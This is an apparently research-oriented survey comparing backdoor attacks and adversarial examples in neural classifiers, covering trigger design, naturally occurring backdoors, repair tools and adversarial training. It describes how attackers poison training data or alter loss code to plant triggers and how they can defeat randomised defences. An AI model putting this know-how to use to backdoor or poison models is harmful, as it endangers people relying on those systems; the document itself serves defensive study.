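A backdoor attacker needs access to the network's development but may need to know very little about the network. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add a few images to the training data but knows neither the rest of the data nor the network's architecture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker changes only the code that computes the loss. During training, this code copies the images, adds the trigger to the copies, and adds a second loss that falls as the network learns to give them the attacker's labels. The attacker never sees the data or the finished network.

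In most backdoor attacks, the attacker must plant the backdoor and later add the trigger to an input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore consider ordinary pixel triggers weaker than adversarial attacks that achieve the same effect on an unaltered network. Backdoor attacks do require more access, but an adversarial attacker has to find a perturbation that works, while someone with a backdoor already knows what will work.

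Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a fix for adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat that input specially. A network that classifies a yellow square as "speed limit" uses the same ability to classify a red octagon as "stop".

A backdoor trigger can be easier to reuse than an adversarial perturbation, as two attacks using glasses show. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial glasses had to be specially made for each wearer. Their own backdoor responds to an ordinary pair from a shop, so anyone who knows which pair to buy can use it.

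The difference is less clear for input-dependent triggers. PGD also turns each image into an altered one, and the formula for the attack success rate allows T to be a targeted version of PGD, which would have a high success rate on many undefended networks. PGD differs from a planted trigger in that it needs the finished network's gradient for every new image, while Nguyen and Tran's generator learned its patterns together with the network and no longer needs the gradient.

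Defenders can attack their own networks within the box, because they know its centre and radius. They can't do the same for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Even a 3 × 3 greyscale square in a known corner has about 5 × 10^21 possible patterns at 256 levels per pixel, and the trigger may not be a square. Defenders who have the training data can look for poisoned images, but those who download a finished network often can't.

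### Why size does not separate them

Tao and colleagues note that a trigger may be visible, as long as people still give the image the same label. However, triggers can also be smaller than many adversarial perturbations. These are the sizes of three triggers on a 28 × 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Trigger | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white pixel on a black corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
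| White 3 × 3 square on a black corner | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Pattern blended over the whole image at 5% opacity | Up to 784 | Up to 1.4 | Up to 0.05 |

The white square changes only 9 of 784 pixels but lies outside every L-infinity box with a radius below 1. The blended pattern can change every pixel and still fit easily inside a box of radius 0.1. Blending changes the image by

T(x) − x = 0.05(k − x)

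and since k and x both lie between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by more than 0.05.

If this blended pattern changes the label of x0, then T(x0) is also an adversarial example of x0 at radius 0.1, even though someone planted the response. A proof of local robustness at x0 with this radius shows that no pattern blended in this way can change the label of that image, but it does not rule out a change caused by the white square.

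The same backdoor can also respond to triggers of different strengths. Turner and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 images with small corner patterns that changed each affected intensity by at most 16 of 255 steps, twice the usual radius for that data set. They then tested the trained networks with the same patterns at full strength, in black and white. Wherever the faint trigger had an attack success rate above 20%, the full-strength trigger raised it to almost 100%. So even if a faint trigger fits inside the L-infinity box, the attacker may use a stronger version that does not.

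### Universal perturbations and adversarial patches

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change δ, usually with a small L-infinity norm, that changes the network's predicted labels for most images. A network that has one therefore has adversarial examples near most images, but a network can have adversarial examples near every image even if no single δ works on most of them.

The two papers that compare universal perturbations with backdoors describe these perturbations differently. Tao and colleagues say they have no specific target label, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they produce a label of the attacker's choice. If a universal perturbation δ has a target label, we can set T(x) = clip(x + δ) and calculate an attack success rate exactly as for a trigger. The perturbation still isn't a backdoor, because nobody altered the network to respond to it.

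An adversarial patch is a fixed pattern that covers part of the image, and its pixels can take any value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that it has the same effect as a patch trigger but works on an unaltered network. They add that one can make an adversarial patch for any image classifier if the patch is large enough, so some defences search for patches and treat an unusually small one as the sign of a backdoor. Planted triggers can be as small as the single pixel that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used in their own attack on an ImageNet classifier.

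### Natural backdoors in normally trained models

Tao and colleagues asked whether patterns like those in backdoor attacks also work on models that nobody has poisoned. By their definition, an accurate model has a natural backdoor if a fixed transformation makes it give a chosen label to most images of one or more classes, while people would still give those images their original labels. The definition doesn't depend on how the weakness arose, whereas a backdoor in the usual sense is planted.

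Researchers downloaded 56 normally trained models: 20 for ImageNet, 20 for CIFAR-10, 14 for text and 2 for analysing computer programs. To find a trigger, they adjusted its pattern and mask by gradient descent to lower the loss for the target label, with a penalty on the trigger's size. Most searches on image models used 100 or 300 images. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the trigger in the planted attack it imitated.

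They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found 24, 53 and 65. The scanners found only patches, so part of the difference comes from searching for more kinds of trigger. The total also depends on how many targets they tried. For each kind of trigger, they tried only five or six target labels when searching for triggers that work on all classes, and three to five pairs of classes when searching for triggers that work on one class.

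An unplanted patch for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, covered 0.9% of the image and produced the target label on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch used for comparison, in another network, covered 4.6%. A small patch is therefore not reliable evidence that someone planted a backdoor. Adding the word "tomatoes" to test film reviews made a sentiment classifier label 90% of them negative.

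The results for the 20 CIFAR-10 models varied widely with the kind of trigger:

| Kind of trigger | Average success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% | 99.9% to 100% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9% to 95.5% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% | 61.3% to 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5% to 94.4% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 57.7% | 37.5% to 82.1% |
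| Slight warping | 31.5% | 18.9% to 46.4% |

These are the highest rates among the target labels Tao and colleagues tried, measured on the whole test set, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. They concluded that natural warping backdoors do not exist. They were not surprised by the near-perfect rate for half-images. If half of a picture shows an aeroplane and half a car, people might reasonably choose either label, so these cases are weak evidence of a defect.

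Tao and colleagues based the blended patterns on a planted attack that uses an opacity of up to 0.2, which allows a pixel to change by up to 51 of 255 steps. That is more than six times the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so a network could be locally robust at that radius around every test image and still have a natural backdoor of this kind.

They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. To test this, they looked for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then applied them to five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers succeeded on more than 70% of images, though one that altered the style of the whole image worked on only about 50% for three of the models. Like Szegedy and colleagues' transfer experiments, these results suggest that the models learned some of the same misleading features. They don't show which features,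 or whether a different data set would have prevented the problem.

Natural backdoors are similar to targeted universal perturbations but allow a wider range of changes. The attacker searches for them in a trained model, as in other adversarial attacks, and can then reuse them on new inputs, as with a planted trigger.

### If both are features

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that backdoors and adversarial examples work the same way. Both add a feature to the input that the network treats as evidence for a class. An adversarial attacker analyses the network to find such a feature, while a backdoor attacker puts one there during training.

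In the linear example, both attacks change the same weighted sum, the score. The backdoor trigger, a white corner pixel, lowers the score by 5. An attacker limited to a radius of 0.1 can lower it by 1.566 using the other 783 pixels, and by another 0.5 by raising the corner pixel to 0.1, which uses the planted weight.

Even if Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov are right about deep networks too, the two defects differ in who chose the feature. A backdoor attacker can pick a Post-it note, a name or a single pixel before the network exists, while an adversarial attacker has to use whatever features ordinary training has left in the network. Training a new network on clean data with uncompromised code would therefore remove the link between the Post-it note and "speed limit", because no training example would pair the two, but the new network would have adversarial examples of its own. Similarly, in the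 linear example, setting the corner weight to zero would remove the backdoor, but the attack on the other 783 pixels would still flip the label.

An inspector may not be able to tell from a network's behaviour which defect it has. A small patch that makes the network classify nine images out of ten as "bird" could be a planted trigger or a natural backdoor like those Tao and colleagues found. To tell them apart, the inspector would need evidence about how the network was made, such as the training data, the code or an honestly trained network for comparison.

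## What must a repair achieve in each case?

A repair changes a trained network so that it satisfies a property it previously violated, while keeping its other behaviour. Whether the defect is a backdoor or a lack of robustness, the repaired network F must label altered images correctly and stay accurate on ordinary ones. The two tasks differ in which altered images F must label correctly and in how much the repairer knows about them.

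### The two specifications

A robustness repair starts from n images, x_1 to x_n, and a radius r. It requires

C_F(x) = C_N(x_i) for every x in B(x_i, r) and every i

A backdoor repair requires

C_F(T(x)) = c(x) for every ordinary image x

where T applies the trigger and c(x) is the true label of x.

| | Robustness repair | Backdoor repair |
|---|---|---|
| Images that F must label correctly | Every image in each of n boxes | One triggered version of each ordinary image |
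| Required label | The original network's label for the centre of the box | The true label |
| What the repairer knows | The centres and the radius | Often neither the trigger nor the target label |
| Other requirements | Accuracy on ordinary images, and more robustness around images outside the list | Accuracy on ordinary images |

A robustness repair uses N's label for x_i as the required label, so nobody has to label anything. The repair also preserves any mistake N makes at x_i, so a repairer should start from images that N classifies correctly. A backdoor repair can't use N's label for the triggered image, because that is usually the attacker's label. If the repairer has the clean original x, they can usually use N's label for x, since a backdoored network is accurate on most clean images. If the repairer has only the triggered image, a person has to supply the label.

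Random testing can check whether a repair has removed a known trigger's effect, but not whether it has made F robust throughout a box B(x_i, r). Suppose the repairer adds the trigger to 1,000 randomly chosen test images, and F labels them all correctly. Then, with 95% confidence, F mislabels fewer than about 0.3% of triggered images from the same source. Testing 1,000 random points in the box doesn't support a similar conclusion about attacks, because random sampling almost never finds the worst point in the box.

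Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, call a repair point-wise if it corrects a finite list of inputs, and region-wise if at least one of its input sets contains infinitely many points. They treat adversarial attacks as a region-wise task and backdoors as a point-wise task, in which the list contains observed images with the trigger.

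Repairing a region can take much longer than repairing individual points. Ma and colleagues tested APRNN, an earlier tool that corrects weights with a linear-programming solver. When it succeeded in correcting 50 triggered images on the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG, it took between 142 and 1,748 seconds. On a much smaller MNIST network, it took more than 12,000 seconds on average to repair a single box with only 16 free dimensions. APRNN has to process every corner of the box, and a box with 16 free dimensions has 65,536 corners. A box in which all 784 pixels could vary would have 2^784 corners.

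### Three aims for a robustness repair

Chi and colleagues, who developed the repair method PatchPro, start from a list of adversarial examples. Each example x_i* comes from an attack on an image x_i, and the list can be much shorter than the training set. They want the repaired network to meet three aims:

- It labels every listed example x_i* correctly.
- It is locally robust in every neighbourhood B(x_i, r).
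- It keeps its accuracy, and it is locally robust around as many other images in the data set as possible.

Local robustness means that F gives every image in the box the same label, but that label could be wrong. If F also gives x_i* the correct label, C_N(x_i), then it gives every image in the box that label.

Chi and colleagues say their task differs from backdoor repair because correcting the listed examples is not enough. The network must also have no other adversarial examples near them, and the improvement should extend to the rest of the data set. Only the first of these two requirements is a real difference. A backdoor repair must also generalise, because one that corrects 50 triggered images but leaves the trigger working on all others has failed.

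### Five measures of success

Chi and colleagues use five measures to evaluate a robustness repair:

| Measure | Images tested | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repair success rate | The listed examples x_i* | The share for which C_F(x_i*) = C_N(x_i) |
| Repair generalisation rate | Ten other adversarial examples from each B(x_i, r) | The share that F labels correctly |
| Defence success rate | Images that AutoAttack produces against F in each B(x_i, r) | The share of neighbourhoods in which all of them keep the label C_N(x_i) |
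| Defence generalisation success rate | Images that AutoAttack produces against F around each test image x | The share of test images for which all of them keep the label C_N(x) |
| Drawdown | Ordinary test images | The accuracy of N minus the accuracy of F |

The repair generalisation rate uses examples that fooled the original network, whereas the defence success rate uses a fresh attack on the repaired network. The fresh attack is a much harder test because the attacker can look for weaknesses that the repair missed or created. Proving local robustness would still need a verifier, even if the defence success rate were 100%.

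The defence generalisation success rate is close to robust accuracy, but it compares F's label with N's label. By its formula, an input can therefore count as a success when F preserves N's mistake.

Drawdown can also miss changes. If F corrects 200 of N's errors on 10,000 test images but makes 200 new ones, drawdown is zero, although at least 4% of the predicted labels have changed. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have no true labels, Chi and colleagues instead report the share of test inputs on which F and N disagree, which would count such changes.

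An earlier example with a single number as input shows how a repair can correct every listed failure and still leave every neighbourhood unsafe. The centre is x0 = 0, the radius is 1, and the margin is

m(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Every x above 0.8 or below −0.8 is an adversarial example. Suppose the repairer's list contains only x* = 1, where the margin is −0.2. Changing the weight on ReLU(x) from −1 to −0.6 gives

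m(x) = 0.8 − 0.6·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The margin at x = 1 is now 0.2, and no adversarial examples remain to the right of the centre. Nothing has changed on the left, so the margin at x = −1 is still −0.2.

Suppose a repairer has 100 images whose neighbourhoods all behave like this one, with the known adversarial examples always on the right. The repair success rate is 100% and the drawdown on these images is zero. If the other adversarial examples in the test are split evenly between the two sides, the repair generalisation rate is 50%. But a new attack can succeed in every neighbourhood by searching on the left, so the defence success rate is zero.

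Chi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used APRNN to repair a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 listed examples and a radius of 8/255. APRNN corrected all 1,000 examples, a repair success rate of 100%, and 59% of the other adversarial examples in the same neighbourhoods. But AutoAttack still found adversarial examples in all 1,000 neighbourhoods, and the defence generalisation success rate was zero. The repair also lowered ordinary accuracy by 19.5 percentage points.

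### Avoiding the attacker's label and restoring the correct one

A backdoor repair can reduce the attack success rate to zero without making the network classify triggered images correctly. Suppose a trigger makes a network label 95 of 100 stop signs as speed limit signs, and a repair makes it label those 95 as warning signs. The attack success rate falls from 95% to zero, but a car that relies on the network will still not stop at those 95 signs.

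Ma and colleagues therefore require F to label triggered images correctly, which they describe as a stronger condition than avoiding the target label. If F correctly labels a fraction a of the triggered images from outside the target class, the attack success rate on them is at most 1 − a. But a low attack success rate does not guarantee any minimum accuracy on these images unless there are only two classes.

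The weaker requirement can be enough for some uses. If an attacker wants a face-recognition system to identify anyone wearing certain glasses as the company director, any other label keeps the attacker out of the director's office. A system used for driving, however, has to produce the correct label.

Robustness repair doesn't usually have this ambiguity, because any change of label violates local robustness. The ambiguity arises only if the repairer cares about targeted attacks alone, since moving an adversarial example from the target label to another wrong one would then count as a success.

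### What a few failures reveal

Images with the same trigger are misclassified for the same reason. If the trigger is a white square in one corner, a repairer can spot it by comparing a few triggered images, and may find units in the network that respond to it, as Gu and colleagues did. A faint pattern blended over the whole image is harder to see, and input-dependent triggers may have no visible pattern in common, but in both cases the network has still learned one planted response to all the triggered images.

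Adversarial examples may not share a cause in this way. Chi and colleagues argue that these attacks involve "intricate mixtures of features", so changing a few weights to correct a small set of examples is unlikely to protect against others. They cite a theoretical paper by Allen-Zhu and Li for the claim about features. They contrast these attacks with backdoors, which they call simpler threats, but their experiments include no backdoors and so do not test the comparison.

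The earlier linear classifier shows how a difference in causes could affect a repair. Setting the planted corner weight to zero removes the backdoor, but the other 783 pixels can still lower the clean score of 1 by 1.566, or 0.002 each. Keeping the score positive by removing weights alone would require removing another 284, even if the clean score stayed at 1. Raising the classifier's constant term would protect this digit with a single change, but would make digits of the other class easier to attack.

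Those small weights may also be useful. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial perturbations exploit "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label of ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image slightly until a network classified it as another class, then relabelled it as that class. Nearly all of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless classified many ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help predict the classes in ordinary images.

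If adversarial examples exist mainly because the network relies on information that also makes it accurate, a robustness repair has to stop it from using that information, so we should expect some loss of clean accuracy. A backdoor repair can in principle avoid this loss, because clean images don't contain the trigger and the network can classify them just as well without responding to it. A repair method may still reduce clean accuracy, because the weights that respond to the trigger may also help classify clean images.

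The experiment shows that non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different cause, interference between overlapping features. On their account, the perturbation need not contain anything that predicts the new label. A repair would have to reduce the overlap, which could lower accuracy if the network represented fewer features as a result. On either account, one adversarial example reveals only some of what an attacker could exploit.

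### Tools applied to both defects

Two groups have tested one repair tool on both defects. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) corrects a network by changing a few weights in a single layer. For each class, the tool compares images that the network gets wrong with images it gets right, and selects the weights that carry more signal on the failures. It adds an unknown correction to each of these weights. A constraint solver then looks for values that make the network classify the failures correctly without changing its labels for the other images. The tool combines the corrected networks, one per class, into a single classifier.

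Repairs to the last layer used only five failures, five correctly classified images and five adjustable weights per class, plus up to 100 clean training images for the backdoor and adversarial tasks. With more weights or images, the problem often had no solution. A solution guarantees the right label only for the images given to the solver.

Their example of an adversarial repair, a small network with two inputs, shows how little such a guarantee may cover. The network correctly puts the input (0, 1) in class 1 but puts (0.6, 1) in class 0. Raising one weight from 1.5 to 1.6 corrects the second input, with scores of 5.95 for class 1 and 5.91 for class 0. But calculating the repaired network's scores at (0.6, 0.95) gives 5.86 for class 0 and 5.52 for class 1. That input is also within 0.6 of (0, 1) in both coordinates, so the repaired network is still not locally robust at (0, 1).

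In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen repair a network without changing its weights. Their tool, DefEnSyn, inserts a program of up to ten instructions before the network's last layer. Each instruction replaces one of that layer's input values. For example, one instruction replaces the third value with the hundredth plus 3.267. The aim is to replace values that an attack disturbs with values it disturbs less. The tool searches for programs that give high accuracy on 750 training images and on attacked versions of them. To defend against adversarial attacks, it keeps 30 programs and picks one at random each time the network receives an image.

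The results for the two tools look contradictory:

| Tool | Data set and network | Attack | Accuracy under attack before repair | After repair | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNrepair | MNIST | Backdoor | 10.38% | 55.94% | −3.11 |
| NNrepair | MNIST | Adversarial, r = 0.05 | 28.37% | 38.77% | −3.14 |
| NNrepair | CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 15.89% | 19.66% | −0.61 |
| DefEnSyn, 30 programs | CIFAR-10 | Same backdoor | 15.89% | 34.18% | −1.97 |
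| DefEnSyn, one program | CIFAR-10 | Same backdoor | 15.89% | 43.06% | −1.57 |
| DefEnSyn, 30 programs | ImageNet, ConvNeXt | Adversarial, r = 4/255 | 7.69% | 77.38% | −0.20 |
| DefEnSyn, 30 programs | ImageNet, DeiT | Adversarial, r = 4/255 | 4.99% | 76.44% | −0.44 |

NNrepair did better on backdoors than on adversarial examples. On MNIST, it raised accuracy by 45.56 points on triggered digits and by 10.40 points on adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 3.77 points for the backdoor and 0.34 for adversarial images. Before repair, accuracy on the triggered MNIST digits was 10.38%. About a tenth of MNIST digits are sevens, the attacker's target label, so the trigger worked on almost all the digits that weren't sevens.

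These gains are probably overestimates. Usman and colleagues tried several ways of combining the corrected networks and reported whichever did best on the test images. They note that users would need a separate set of images to make this choice. Their adversarial test also used a fixed set of images made with the fast gradient sign method, not a fresh attack on each repaired network. The 10.40-point gain is therefore closer to a generalisation rate than to a defence success rate.

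DefEnSyn's results on adversarial examples and backdoors are not directly comparable, although those on adversarial examples appear much better. The adversarial tests used large ImageNet classifiers, while the backdoor test used a small CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of only 72.26%. The random choice of programs also affects the comparison. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen attacked the repaired ImageNet networks with Square Attack, and when each query may go through a different program, it is harder to tell which of the attack's random changes help.

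A test with a single program removes this effect. On the DeiT classifier, and on a ResNet-18 under an L2 attack, one program did not increase robust accuracy. The tool had searched for programs that worked on adversarial images made for the original network, but an attacker who could query the repaired network found new adversarial images. Against the backdoor, a single program worked better than 30, because the attacker used the same white square before and after the repair.

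This is the best evidence in the two papers that backdoors are simpler to repair, although the networks still differ. It also suggests that the large gains on ImageNet come mostly from making the search harder, and that many adversarial examples remain. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested only attackers who can query the network but cannot see inside it. An attacker who has the weights could average the gradient over all 30 programs, as attackers have done with other randomised defences.

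### Repairing without knowing the trigger

Both tools relied on information that a real repairer may lack. Usman and colleagues took the failures to repair from 600 training images containing the trigger, and Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen gave DefEnSyn the attack, so the tool could add the trigger to any image. Even if repairing a backdoor is simple under these conditions, it may be very hard for someone who has downloaded a network and doesn't know what its trigger looks like.

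Ma and colleagues assume something in between. The repairer has noticed some failures in use and knows their correct labels, but has no formula for T. In one of their tests, a pattern blended over CIFAR-10 images triggered a backdoor in a ResNet-18, and the repairer had 50 triggered images. APRNN corrected all 50, but the network's accuracy on other triggered images rose only from 10.0% to 16.7%. The initial 10.0% is no more than one would expect from images that already belonged to the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 77.1%.

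Ma and colleagues' own tool, ProRepair, also corrected all 50 images but reached 68.0% on the others, with a clean accuracy of 90.4%. It changes the earlier layers, which extract features, and leaves the final ones alone. The 50 images were therefore enough for a repair that generalised fairly well, but the failures' shared cause did not guarantee such a repair. As with adversarial examples, proving that the listed failures were fixed gave little assurance about the rest.

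With no triggered images, the repairer can't check the backdoor specification, because it contains the unknown T, and so can't tell whether a repair has worked. This is the strongest reason to doubt that backdoors are simpler. Someone repairing robustness may find it hard to make F satisfy the requirement on B(x_i, r), but knows what the requirement is and can give it to a verifier. Some backdoor removal methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the network, but the repairer then has to trust the reconstruction.

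Another option is to choose a family of possible triggers and require F to resist all of them:

C_F(T(x)) = c(x) for every ordinary x and every T in the family

Suppose the family contains every 3 × 3 patch on a 28 × 28 grey image. For one image and one position, the patched versions form a box in which nine pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 and the other 775 stay fixed. There are 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the requirement covers 676 boxes per image. A verifier could check each box as it would a local robustness property. If F passed, no 3 × 3 patch could change the label F gives that image, whatever the attacker had planted. But the proof would not cover a 4 × 4 patch or a blended pattern.

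The family could instead contain every change of at most r per pixel. The repaired model would then have to be robust to L-infinity perturbations around every ordinary image, which is at least as demanding as Chi and colleagues' task. So when the trigger is unknown, a backdoor repair with a proof also has to be region-wise, and the repairer has to guess which regions to include.

A repair that must cover a broad family must also do more than undo the attacker's work. Tao and colleagues found effective patches in all 20 of their normally trained CIFAR-10 models, so a network that nobody has tampered with may fail the same requirement.

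## How well can local robustness be repaired?

Researchers can make a network more robust by training it on attacked versions of a whole data set, or by repairing a trained network using a short list of its failures. Training has worked better against fresh attacks on new images. Repair can come with a proof, but so far only for small networks, small regions or a limited list of neighbourhoods.

### Adversarial training

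Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss in each image's neighbourhood. For training images x_1 to x_n with correct labels y_1 to y_n, it looks for the weights θ that

minimise (1/n) Σ_i max { L(x, y_i) : x in B(x_i, r) }

In this min-max problem, an attacker maximises the loss inside each box and the trainer minimises the resulting loss. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so Aleksander Mądry and colleagues proposed approximating it with PGD in 2017. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the images PGD found. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

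For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution, because the lowest score in the box is s(x0) − r‖w‖₁. The digit in the earlier example has a clean score of 1 and a worst-case score of −0.568. With the two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^−s), its loss is 0.31 on the clean image and 1.02 on the worst one. Training on the worst-case loss penalises a large ‖w‖₁.

The same formula shows why robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose one pixel adds 0.05|w_i| on average to the score of the correct class. At r = 0.1, an attacker can subtract 0.1|w_i| through that pixel. Ordinary training tends to keep the weight because it helps on clean images, but adversarial training tends to shrink it because the attacker can subtract more than the pixel adds on average.

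TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Write p(x) for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. For each image, TRADES minimises

L(x_i, y_i) + β · max { KL(p(x_i) ‖ p(x)) : x in B(x_i, r) }

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in the prediction within the box. It doesn't use the correct label, so it is close to the definition of local robustness. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

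The earlier image's scores change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.4, 1.5 and 0. If this is the worst change in the box, the clean loss is 0.41, the divergence is 0.12, and the TRADES loss with β = 6, a common choice, is 1.15. Mądry and colleagues' version would use only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.86.

Neither method proves local robustness, because training uses only a finite number of the infinitely many possible adversarial examples, as Yang and colleagues point out.

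### How robust the best trained networks are

Sven Gowal and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in 2020, and Brian Bartoldson and colleagues led it in 2024. Chang Liu and colleagues took the lead on ImageNet in 2023 with Swin-L, a large vision transformer.

| Data set and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
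| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

(TRADES used a radius of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.)

Even for the 2024 CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeed on about one in five of the images that it classifies correctly. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network's, but this gap understates how much robust training lowers accuracy, because the 2024 network is much larger and its training data also included a very large number of computer-generated images. On ImageNet, ordinary training gives Swin-L a clean accuracy of about 86%, and robust training lowers it by about seven points.

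Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from their scaling results that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some no longer match their original labels. Part of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy may therefore come from the choice of radius rather than the networks.

### Searching for new weights directly

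A repairer who wants a proof could ask a solver for weights that satisfy the property. A verifier keeps the weights fixed and checks whether every x in the box gets the right label. A repairer has to find weights for which this is true:

there exist weights θ such that, for every x in B(x0, r), C_F(x) is the required label

In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) gave this problem to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. They let the solver change only a few weights and looked for a repaired network whose decision boundaries stayed close to the original's.

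Searching for repaired weights is harder than verification because checking each candidate set of weights is a verification problem. Verification is NP-complete, while the search belongs to a class called Σ2, which most computer scientists believe to be harder. The constraints also multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs, and the solver's running time on such constraints can grow double-exponentially with the number of variables. Cohen and Stricman could repair networks with up to a few hundred parameters, whereas ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

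Yang and colleagues instead combined proof with retraining. Their method computes exactly which inputs lead to unsafe outputs, adds examples from those regions to the training data, retrains, and repeats until a check finds no unsafe region. They repaired every network they tried, for aircraft collision avoidance and simulated rocket landing, with little loss of performance. But as in branch-and-bound, the number of cases can double with each ReLU, so the method is practical for small controllers but not for image classifiers.

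### Turning repair into linear constraints

PRDNN, REASSURE and APRNN avoid the hard search by making the problem linear. If the repairer changes only the last layer, the values entering that layer stay fixed for a given image, so the margin is a linear function of the weight changes.

For example, suppose that two units enter the last layer with values 1 and 2, and that their weights in the margin against one rival class are 0.5 and −0.4. The margin is 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3, so the rival wins. If the repairer changes the weights by d1 and d2, the margin becomes −0.3 + d1 + 2d2. The original label wins or ties when

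d1 + 2d2 ≥ 0.3

Changing both weights by 0.1 is enough, and the repair fails if each weight must change by less than that. With ten classes, each image gives nine such inequalities, so 50 images give 450. A linear-programming solver then finds the smallest changes that satisfy all of them, or shows that no changes can.

An earlier layer is harder to repair because changing its weights can switch later ReLUs on or off, and the output is then no longer linear in the changes. Ma and colleagues explain that the three tools therefore keep the on-or-off status of the relevant ReLUs fixed. PRDNN uses two copies of the network, one to decide which ReLUs are on and another to hold the changed weights. APRNN keeps the original architecture and adds constraints that fix the status. REASSURE leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each failure, which acts only in the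 region of inputs where the original network is linear.

This approach can extend to a box if every ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout it. The margin is then a linear function of x within the box, so its lowest value is at a corner. A repair that makes the margin positive at every corner therefore makes it positive everywhere in the box.

However, even a box with 16 free coordinates has 65,536 (2^16) corners, which give 589,824 inequalities when there are ten classes. Ma and colleagues report that APRNN's linear program for a space of this size had more than a billion coefficients and needed over 200 GB of memory.

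Checking the corners is also not enough if any ReLU changes status inside the box. Take the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.2, for x in [−1, 1]

It equals 0.8 at both ends but −0.2 in the middle. To exclude such cases, the repair has to stop the ReLUs from switching anywhere in the box. This rules out many repairs that would otherwise work, and sometimes leaves the solver with no solution.

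### Correcting the list without removing the weakness

Chi and colleagues tested these tools on MNIST alongside their own, PatchPro. They also tested CARE, which tries to find the units responsible for the failures and adjusts them by heuristic search, without a proof. The results below are for their smaller fully connected network, with 50 listed adversarial examples and r = 0.1. "Defence" means that AutoAttack failed against the repaired network, either in the neighbourhoods of the 50 listed images or around test images.

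| Tool | Listed examples corrected | Other adversarial examples corrected | Defence, listed images | Defence, test images | Drawdown, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 24.2% | 0% | 0% | 71.3 |
| APRNN | 100% | 32.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.9 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 8% | 20.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 86.8 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 0.0 |

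PRDNN corrected every listed example, but AutoAttack found a new adversarial example in all 50 neighbourhoods. PRDNN's defence rate on this network was still zero with as many as 1,000 listed examples. The linear program constrains the network only at the listed points, so an attacker can move to a nearby unconstrained point. APRNN had the same weakness, and it corrected none of the examples when the list contained 100 or more.

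REASSURE caused no drawdown because its patches affect very few inputs, which is also why it did almost nothing for other adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues compare it to a look-up table.

The network retrained with TRADES had probably collapsed and was giving every image the same label. Its accuracy fell 86.8 points, from about 96.6% to 9.8%, which is the share of MNIST test digits that are zeros. A network that always gives the same label is locally robust everywhere, because no perturbation can change its output, but it is almost useless as a classifier.

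TRADES did much better on the convolutional network in the same experiments. At r = 0.1, its defence rate on test images rose from 44.9% with 50 samples to 67.8% with 1,000, and the drawdown stayed below one point. The network and the amount of data both affect the result, so the collapse is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

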